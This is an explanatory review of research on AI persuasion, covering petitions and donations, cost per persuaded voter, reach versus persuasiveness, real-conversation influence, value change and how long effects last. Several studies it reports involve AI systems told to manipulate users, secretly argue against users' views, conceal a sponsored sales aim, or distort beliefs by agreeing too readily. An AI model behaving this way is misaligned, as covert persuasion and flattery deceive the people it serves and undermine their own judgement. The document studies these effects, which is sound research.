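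Each person saw a petition that matched their final view. Someone who had come to oppose facial recognition saw a petition against it, while someone who still favoured it saw one in favour. Under the paper's definition, a signature counted only if the petition was on the AI's side. Changing people's beliefs could therefore raise the count without making anyone more willing to sign, because more people would see a petition on the AI's side.

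The counts allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If everyone who started on the AI's side stayed there, about 69% of people in the card group and 77% in the AI group finished on it. If both groups were equally ready to sign, the share signing for the AI's side would rise from 34% to about 38%, which is more than half of the observed increase. The design can test whether an AI can produce signatures for its side, but not whether people act without changing their beliefs, because the researchers built a link between belief and action into the task.

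In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. The AI had by far its largest effects on beliefs in these experiments. More people also invested a real bonus, but the money went into whatever mix they had chosen, so this shows they were more willing to back their own plan, whichever fund the AI had recommended. The AI may have made them more confident, as Claude did in the quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues. It did not clearly make them more interested in consulting a professional about their own savings.

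Health is the domain where the AI changed people's beliefs but not their actions. People compared two fictional supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that could leave them groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The AI told to manipulate got more people to switch their preference, but it did not get more people to pay for a trial or ask for advice. The AI without that instruction had no clear effect on switching and was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

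The outcome was poorly suited to detecting a link between belief and action. The trial was for whichever supplement the person now preferred, so someone who bought it would count as a buyer whether or not the AI had changed their preference. Purchases would rise only if the conversation made people keener on supplements in general, and it probably didn't. Participants rated the AI as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may be due to the model's safeguards. The health cards, which quoted supposed users of the supplements, were also more persuasive than the cards on other subjects.

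Domains with larger effects on beliefs also had larger effects on actions. The two belief effects averaged 31 percentage points in finance, 14 in policy and 5 in health, and the two action effects averaged about 6.5, 4.7 and 1.2 points. This is weak evidence that the two are related. But three domains would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, the actions differed between domains, and the policy petition's count included belief change. As with the older research on intentions, comparing very different situations may reveal a link that is hard to see among variants of one conversation.

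Counting how often a model tries to manipulate people is not a good substitute for measuring whether it succeeds. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in their effects on beliefs, petitions or donations.

### India

People in India were more likely than those in the UK and the United States to take the offered actions on policy and health, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. Using belief change to predict action would have wrongly ranked India below the other two countries.

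However, these rates combine everyone in each country, including people who saw only the cards, so they do not show that the AI had a larger effect on action in India. People there might have been more willing to sign or donate regardless of what they had read. The bonus may also have meant something different to them, and crowd-workers may differ between countries in ways unrelated to nationality. To compare the AI's influence, one would need the difference between the AI group and the cards-only group within each country.

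For a forecaster, the main lesson of the country comparison is that the amount of action depends partly on how many people would have acted anyway, which a belief score doesn't measure. If 5% of people in one country and 25% in another would respond to a request anyway, the second country will produce more action even if the AI is equally persuasive in both.

### Intentions, messages and vaccines

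People often don't do what they say they will, which psychologists call the *intention–behaviour gap*. According to McDermott (2016), the average correlation between intentions and behaviour is 0.53, so intentions account for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in what people do.

Experiments that change people's intentions are a better test. In those that Webb and Sheeran pooled in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change*, intentions rose by 0.66 standardised units and behaviour by 0.36. McDermott regards this evidence as less convincing than the correlation. But if one unit of intention is worth 0.53 units of behaviour, a rise of 0.66 should produce

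**0.66 × 0.53 ≈ 0.35**

which is almost exactly what the experiments found. They don't reveal an extra loss on the way from intention to action beyond the one already visible in the correlation.

People may also overstate their intentions when they can tell what a study is for. Ji (2026) raises this concern about health messages in *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior*. It applies at least as much when an AI has spent seven minutes urging someone to sign up, because agreeing to do something later takes no effort and ends the conversation politely.

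Saccardo and colleagues (2024), whose work Hackenburg and colleagues cite on mismatches between attitudes and behaviour, ran field trials of text messages about COVID-19 boosters. Some of the messages had raised people's intentions to get vaccinated in an online study. When the researchers sent them to real patients, they did no detectably better than simple reminders.

The largest body of evidence points against the need to measure action separately. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies that compared two versions of a message, covering 22 kinds of variation. The versions' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The review's main conclusion is that message designers can usually do without measuring behaviour, yet Hackenburg and colleagues include it among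 their evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond.

The review deserves weight because comparing versions of a message is much like comparing prompts for a chatbot. But both findings could be right. Changing the wording of a message usually has little effect on any outcome, so its effects on different outcomes can look similar because they are all close to zero, even if one is not much use for predicting another. The AI strategies also differed in more than wording. Some aimed to change what people thought of the cause and others to get them to act, and one would expect attitudes to be a misleading guide to action when comparing these two kinds of strategy.

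O'Keefe found that intentions were an especially good guide to which message would change behaviour more. If that also holds for AI persuasion, asking people what they plan to do would be a better cheap test than asking what they think, even though it would overstate the size of the effect. The petition studies compared signatures with attitudes, not intentions, so they don't show whether this is true.

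## The case that reach matters more than persuasiveness

Researchers paid most participants in the AI persuasion experiments. Few people would spend ten minutes debating tax with a chatbot unpaid. On this view, quiz scores and effects on opinion are both poor guides to how AI will affect a whole society.

### Audiences vary more than arguments

Ben Tappin, who worked on the UK experiments with 19 models, makes the general argument in a December 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. It starts from a simple product:

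**total effect = effect per person exposed × number of people exposed**

Either reach or persuasiveness could in principle matter more to a message's total effect, but Tappin argues that reach varies far more in practice. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually have a larger total effect than a very persuasive message with an ordinary audience. Most research measures only the effect per person.

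The AI experiments fit this argument quite well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, AI shifted opinions by about 13 percentage points, less than three times the 4.7 points for ordinary survey participants. If the ordinary participants had each talked to ten times as many people as the AI did, they would have had the larger total effect.

The argument is weaker when the audience is already fixed. If a company with hundreds of millions of users told its assistant to promote a policy, the company would already have an audience, so the effect per person would matter a great deal. Reach and persuasiveness can also affect each other, since an assistant that argues harder may lose users.

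### What a persuaded voter costs

Political campaigns pay for exposure, so one way to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning is by cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) began with two survey experiments. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both increased support, and the effect was about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 some five weeks later.

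In the second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. A different prompt might have helped. The researchers based theirs largely on canvassing techniques such as listening and building rapport, and in the UK experiments a prompt like that did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Chen and colleagues calculated the cost of persuading one person by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the share of people persuaded. They used the 5 pp effect because a campaign needs its effects to last. For ads, they also allowed for people paying less attention outside a survey. They asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain for a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which cut the effect of an ad to 0.05 pp.

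For chatbots, the researchers bought ads on Meta inviting people to chat, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chat, through an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
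| Chat, through a $1 invitation on Meta | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than ads only because Chen and colleagues counted 100% of the survey effect for chatbots and 1% for ads, an assumption they acknowledge may favor the chatbots. If 2.1% were counted for ads, they would cost $48 per persuaded voter, the same as the cheapest chatbot. At the experts' median of 14%, ads would cost about $7. Applying the same 14% to chatbots would raise their cost to between $340 and $530.

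A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who supports a policy in a survey, which isn't the same as someone whose vote has changed.

Chatbots are harder to scale, too. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the $1 invitation, 102 started a conversation and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 supporters.

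In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how people feel about such invitations. In February and March 2026, they asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they cared about and took the opposite side. They randomly varied whether the campaigner was a person or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

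The use of a chatbot made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take part, which averaged 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in the UK on a 7-point scale. But people rated outreach by chatbot as less acceptable, by more than half a point, and said they would be more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. The study did not test persuasion, and participants reacted only to a description. When Chen and colleagues offered people an actual chat and a dollar, about one in 80 accepted.

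### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes much closer to ordinary use. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

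In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without those instructions, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end of the eight weeks, like those in survey experiments.

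The secret arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standardised units and the open chat by 0.36, about ten times as much. The effect on support for a payment of $1,500 a month was 1 percentage point for the secret arguments (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 percentage points for the open chat (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up; the assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the secret-persuasion group had seen it mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform for all three groups. Even then, 40% of the secret-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. They had chosen basic income partly because it fits into conversations about work and money. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

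But rarity explains less of the difference than the reach argument might suggest. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the assistant had no effect on people it never argued with, its average effect on those it reached was

**0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standardised units**

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open chat. Missing the message therefore accounts for a factor of two, and a factor of five remains.

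The arguments were probably weaker because they were short. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences about it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it, and attitudes shifted by 0.17 units. Keeping people on a subject seems to matter as well as reaching them.

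Arguing more forcefully would have made the assistant's attempts to persuade easier to notice. Even though it was instructed to be restrained, people in the secret-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial reason for companies to avoid secret persuasion. However, the number of messages people sent did not detectably fall, and because the researchers were paying them to use the assistant, we can't tell from the experiment whether they would otherwise have left.

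These small effects are similar to those of political advertising. Velez and colleagues compare theirs with 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in which campaign ads shifted vote choice by less than a percentage point on average. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, describes a larger real-world test by Allcott and colleagues. Removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on those people's knowledge, polarisation or behaviour. The test removed ads from both sides, though, so any effects could have cancelled out.

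### From one conversation to an election result

The same logic gives a rough forecast for a whole electorate:

**effect on the result = effect per conversation × share of the public who take part × share who finish × share of the effect left on election day**

Suppose a state is voting on whether to offer in-state tuition to immigrants without legal status. A month before the vote, a campaign shows every adult an ad offering $1 to chat with a persuasive AI.

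| Input | Value | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per conversation | 13 pp | Immediate effect in Chen and colleagues' survey; assumed to apply to votes |
| Share who take part | 1.2% | 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad; assumes the whole public sees it |
| Share who finish | 72% | 73 of the 102 wrote at least two messages; assumed to count as finishing |
| Share of effect left | 38% | About 5 of the 13 pp remained some five weeks later |

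Multiplying these gives about 0.044 pp, or 44 extra supporters for every 100,000 adults. A quiz score could help estimate only the first of the four inputs. If a better model doubled the effect per conversation, the result would still be less than 0.1 pp.

Raising the share of people who take part could do much more. In October 2026, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults found that 8% of Americans were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). If all of them met an AI that argued for the tuition measure, and the other inputs stayed the same, the effect would be about 0.29 percentage points. An effect that size could decide a very close vote, but the assumption behind it is extreme, because people who look up a polling place or a candidate's record wouldn't all end up debating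 tuition.

The result also depends on the subject. In Lin and colleagues' Harris–Trump experiment, each AI had an effect of only about 1.5 percentage points. Combining that figure with the 8% lowers the result to 0.03 percentage points.

A company that secretly instructed its own assistant to argue for one side would have a much larger audience. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* cites surveys suggesting that about half of American adults use chatbots. If all of those chatbots argued for the same side, and the 1 pp effect from the basic-income experiment applied to every user, support among all adults would shift by about 0.5 pp. That is more than ten times the result of the Meta campaign, although the 1 pp effect per user is a small fraction of the 13 pp produced by an open conversation.

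The 0.5 pp figure is very uncertain, because the 1 pp estimate could easily be zero or several times larger. It also assumes that rival companies would all cooperate. A single company might reach far fewer people. In polling by the research group Epoch AI, 4.3% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. Secretly persuading only those people would shift the total by about 0.04 pp, roughly the same as the Meta campaign.

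### When people ask for advice

The main reply to the reach argument is that chatbots no longer need to recruit an audience. More than a billion people use general-purpose assistants, and many ask for advice unprompted. Someone who asks for help choosing a candidate has already given the chatbot an opportunity to influence them, which the basic-income assistant had to wait for.

Voters did make such requests before the November 2026 midterms. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters using AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically against Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to back the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city councillor.

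Requests like hers appear to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. Free Systems similarly found that politics accounted for about half a percent of US Claude conversations in April and May, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May, so it probably also rises before general elections.

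These figures measure use, not whether a conversation changed anyone's vote. They also come from one assistant, which a fairly small share of the public uses. People who discuss politics with a chatbot may be politically engaged and hard to persuade, as Velez and colleagues suggest, but some will ask because they are undecided. One reader of the Free Systems analysis described using chatbots for local races that get almost no news coverage. In such a race, a single answer could provide most of what a voter knows about a candidate.

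Shopping offers better evidence that an assistant can steer a choice someone brings to it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22% of people chose a sponsored product when it appeared among search results. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored products, 61% chose one, and 56% did even when the products were clearly labelled as sponsored. When the chatbot was told to hide its persuasive aim, 41% chose one. As with basic income, concealment weakened the persuasion, but the share was still almost twice that for search. People probably care less about which product they choose than about who governs them, so the effect on votes could be much smaller.

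Another part of the reply is that many small exchanges could add up. The basic-income experiment gives this little support. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would give the assistant. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift detectably more. The weekly surveys also showed no sign of a growing effect. Still, two brief mentions in eight weeks is little exposure, and someone who consults an assistant every day for years could receive hundreds.

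Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future but could gradually reduce trust in institutions.

### Signs of influence in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in real conversations on all subjects. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They separately counted three kinds of possible distortion: conversations that might leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgements that didn't reflect their own values, or lead them to act against those values.

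The researchers first rated each conversation's potential for harm. For beliefs, they rated it severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. For value judgements and actions, they rated it severe if the person routinely handed moral judgements or important decisions to Claude. They then looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as someone acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them.

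| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between the rates for beliefs and actions | None detected |
| Actions | About 0.017% | 0.018% |

(The figure for severe action distortion comes from the rate of 1 in 6,000 in BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Signs of distorted action were slightly more common than severe potential because the researchers also looked for them in moderate cases.)

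These rates are low, but the number of conversations is large. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the number Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, then at these rates about 48,000 a day would show signs of distorted beliefs and 18,000 would show signs of distorted actions.

The study counts signs of influence, but it had no control group, so it can't show how many people would have believed or done the same things without Claude. For example, someone who thinks the government is following them may have thought so for years. The counts could also be too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

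The potential for harm was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The share of conversations with such potential rose in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected changes in the models, the users or who chose to give feedback.

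Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In the basic-income experiment, people liked the assistant slightly less when it argued against their views, so a company might lose customers if its assistant did that. That risk is a much weaker deterrent when an assistant tells people what they want to hear. In Sharma and colleagues' study, assistants most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. A quiz wouldn't measure most of this influence, because it tests how well a model moves people towards an answer someone else has chosen.

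## Whether AI can change what people value

Sharma and colleagues detected no signs of distorted value judgements in real conversations with Claude. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't change people's values, because a chat log rarely shows what someone cared about beforehand or how they behaved afterwards. Experiments can measure people before and after a conversation, but some that are presented as studies of values measure something narrower.

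### Three changes that people call value change

Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that a manager did nothing wrong in promoting his cousin. Her *judgement on one case* has changed, which researchers measure by asking people to rate the act, for example from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). She may still care about fairness as much as ever, and may have changed her rating because the chatbot pointed out that nobody else wanted the job.

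An *attitude to a group* covers more, since it affects how someone reacts to many people. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", like the warmth ratings Coppock and colleagues used. But someone can warm to immigrants after working alongside one without coming to care more about equality in general.

Changing someone's *values* would mean changing how they rank general standards. This should affect how they judge many cases and groups, including ones the persuader never mentioned. Bardi and Goodwin's *Dual Route to value change* describes values as central to a person's sense of self, which is one reason to expect them to change less easily than attitudes.

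The psychologist Milton Rokeach measured values by asking people to rank 18 goals, such as freedom, equality and an exciting life, in order of importance. One goal could move up the ranking only if another moved down. A second list covered ways of behaving, such as being honest. Religion Online's *Faith, Hope and Bigotry* describes one such survey of Americans. Every religious group put peace, family security and freedom near the top and pleasure near the bottom, but Jews ranked equality higher than Christians did.

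Schwartz's questionnaire uses ratings instead. The current version has 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents say how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average:

**priority of a value = rating of that value − average rating of all values**

Suppose a woman rates independence at 4, success at 3, tradition at 4 and concern for others at 5. Her average is 4, so concern for others has a priority of +1. If her rating for success rises to 4, her average becomes 4.25 and the priority of concern for others falls to +0.75, although she cares about others as much as before.

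### Rokeach's experiments

Rokeach found that a short session could change how people ranked their values for more than a year. In *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971), he had students at Michigan State University rank the 18 goals, then showed some of them how earlier students had ranked freedom and equality. The earlier students who had taken part in civil rights activity had put equality 5th and freedom 6th, while those unsympathetic to civil rights had put freedom 2nd and equality 17th. The accompanying text suggested that opponents of civil rights cared a great deal about their own freedom but not about other people's. Comparing these figures with their own rankings, many students would have seen that they too had put freedom far above equality.

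Students who saw the figures went on to rank both values higher and became more favourable to civil rights. They still differed measurably from a control group 15 to 17 months later.

Rokeach also measured behaviour. Some months after the session, and again about a year later, the students received a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a dollar. About one in four of the students who had seen the figures responded to at least one letter, compared with about one in ten in the control group. This makes it harder to argue that the students only gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

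It is less clear why the method worked. Rokeach credited the discomfort of noticing an inconsistency in one's own values, but his text also implied that people who ranked equality low were selfish. In 1972, a graduate student at Michigan State separated these two explanations by changing the wording of the message. When the student replaced freedom with happiness, equality still rose in people's rankings over six weeks, but attitudes to civil rights did not improve. When the student also replaced civil rights with labour unions, nothing changed. If any inconsistency were enough, the version about unions should have worked too. The method may depend on a value that people already feel they ought to rank higher.

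Later experiments also suggest that people's values can change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a review of 25 attempts to change them, which had small to medium effects, and a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Door-to-door canvassing has produced lasting change in attitudes to a group. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), 56 canvassers spoke to voters in South Florida for about ten minutes each. They asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and use that memory to imagine a transgender person's experience. A control group discussed recycling. Among the 501 voters in the experiment, the conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people by more than Americans' average prejudice against gay people fell between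 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months, and support for a law against discrimination also rose.

The same researchers' *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three larger experiments with 6,869 voters. In one of them, exchanging personal stories without judgement reduced hostility towards unauthorised immigrants for at least four months, though by only 0.08 standardised units. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. By contrast, in the UK experiments with AI, a prompt based on this kind of canvassing did worse than one asking for facts and evidence. This may be partly because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to exchange.

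These conversations changed how people felt about particular groups and the policies that affect them. They did so by appealing to something voters already cared about, such as not being judged unfairly, and inviting them to apply it to someone new. A voter could do that without changing where she ranked equality among her values. To show a change in values, the researchers would have had to measure that ranking, or check whether voters also warmed to groups the canvassers never mentioned.

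### Moral advice from a chatbot

Most of the AI evidence concerns single cases. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then showed people one of these answers before asking them whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people.

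Among participants who read ChatGPT's advice in favour of pushing, 63% thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against it. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice.

As in the election experiments, the gap of 38 percentage points is between people pushed in opposite directions, so it overstates the effect of one piece of advice. The analysis also included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, and who may have paid more attention to it than most people would. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but it had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

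*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. The study asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. After rating four of the acts, each person spent five minutes with a chatbot that tried to change the rating. After the other four, they talked about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

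When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating of how immoral the act was fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. The two-week averages are from the 47 people who returned, only 26 of whom had received arguments for strictness.

The design leaves some doubt about how much of the change in ratings the chatbot caused. It argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, so some of the change could have happened without persuasion. The neutral conversations don't rule this out, because their average of 5.4 combined high and low ratings, which would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that supplementary analyses ruled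 it out, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured judgements of particular acts. It didn't show that anyone came to care more or less about fairness, loyalty or kindness in general. Even people's views on how much to punish the same acts showed no consistent lasting change. Asking about cases the chatbot hadn't discussed would have been a better test of values.

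### Writing with a biased assistant

AI can also shift people's opinions without discussing the topic with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

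Some of the same researchers ran two further experiments, with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases favouring the tests. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. A list of the same arguments shifted opinions less. About 30% of those using the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too.

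The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting by people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People's views shifted towards the assistant's side from what the researchers had measured weeks earlier. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Roughly three-quarters of those who used the assistants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

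These are still opinions on particular issues, so Schwartz's warning against inferring values from attitudes applies. The surveys also measured only short-term effects.

### An experiment that measured general values

Rahman and colleagues come closest to testing whether AI changes values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. After each dilemma, participants completed a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire.

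Participants received AI input only on the second dilemma. Three-quarters discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The main outcome compared personal values, such as independence and achievement, with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Relative to the control group, people who talked to an AI shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the model (0.37 to 0.51 standardised units). This is a sizeable effect without any attempt at persuasion. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power. Concern for others fell in priority, but its raw rating changed little, as in the arithmetic example above, so participants did not become clearly less caring.

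After the third dilemma, which people answered without AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and chance could explain all of them. The shift had faded within a session that typically lasted under half an hour, although the gap closed partly because the control group had also moved slightly towards personal values. By a rough calculation, the experiment could have missed a remaining effect of about 0.2 points.

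It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. People who had a conversation spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, and the extra time spent thinking about someone's career might alone make ambition seem more important. A control group that spent the same time thinking or writing without the AI would help separate the two effects.

Rahman and colleagues interpret the result as a change in which values were active while people made a judgement, not in their deeper priorities. Such a change could still affect a decision someone makes during the conversation. No experiment with a control group from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured people's general values before AI use, after it, and again days or months later. A version of Rokeach's experiment would do this well. A chatbot could point out an inconsistency in how someone ranks their values, and the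 researchers could ask that person to rank them again a year later.

### Why people might defer on facts but not on values

A quiz question has an agreed standard of correctness. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu has good reason to accept the answer of a partner who seems better informed, and a bonus for accuracy gives her another reason. There is no such standard for deciding whether freedom matters more than equality. A chatbot may give her better information about what a policy would achieve, but this doesn't make the priorities it expresses better than hers.

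A high quiz score may therefore reflect deference that people would not extend to questions of value. Research on advice offers some support for this. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, note that on matters of judgement or taste, people often want an adviser who resembles them rather than an impartial expert.

But their own experiment complicates the argument. In May 2023, they repeated the bridge dilemma and removed the reasons from some of the advice. They also told some people that the advice came from a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. The analysis covers 1,269 people.

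| Adviser | Reasons given? | Thought pushing was right, after advice to push | Thought pushing was right, after advice not to | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Giving reasons made no detectable difference on the dilemma. On factual questions, Jones and colleagues' adviser was much more persuasive when it held a conversation than when it only stated the wrong answer. If people deferred only where a correct answer exists, we would expect a bare verdict to sway them more on factual questions than on the dilemma.

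The comparison is loose, because Jones and colleagues chose answers that people were confident about, whereas the bridge dilemma offers two bad options. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way to escape such a choice. Participants who took ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority below the middle of the scale on average, so belief in its authority doesn't seem to be why they followed it.

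So people may defer whenever they are torn and have little stake in either answer, whether or not a correct one exists. In that case, a chatbot's success at shifting quiz answers might help predict its influence on one-off moral verdicts, especially about imaginary cases. It would still be a poor guide to changes in values, because people can accept advice about a trolley problem without reconsidering what matters most to them.

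## How long changes in belief, opinion and behaviour last

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift towards personal values was gone within half an hour. Rokeach's students still ranked equality differently from a control group more than a year after a single session. To find out how long an effect lasts, researchers *recontact* people, which means surveying them again after a delay, and work out a *persistence ratio*:

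**persistence ratio = effect at recontact ÷ immediate effect**

If a chatbot raises support for a tax by 10 percentage points and 4 points of that remain a month later, the ratio of the later effect to the initial effect is 40%. Both effects should be measured against a control group.

### Corrected facts

Researchers tested how long the effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 lasted. In summer 2020, they showed a random half of about 2,400 Americans four articles debunking myths, such as the claim that antibiotics cure the disease. The other half read four unrelated articles. That December, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 3,100 people in Great Britain. On a four-point scale, the fact-checks lowered belief in the myths by 0.23 points in the United States and 0.25 in Britain.

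At the next survey, about five weeks later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers detected no remaining effect. Their estimates rule out an effect larger than 0.055 points in the United States and 0.087 in Britain, so the persistence ratio was at most about 24% and 35%, respectively. Giving people the same fact-checks a second time did not detectably help.

Another set of experiments tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Those effects may have faded considerably by then, since a large study could detect an effect that had shrunk by two-thirds. Both sets of results could describe the same decline, even though these seem more encouraging, because these were measured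 at two weeks and the earlier ones after five or more.

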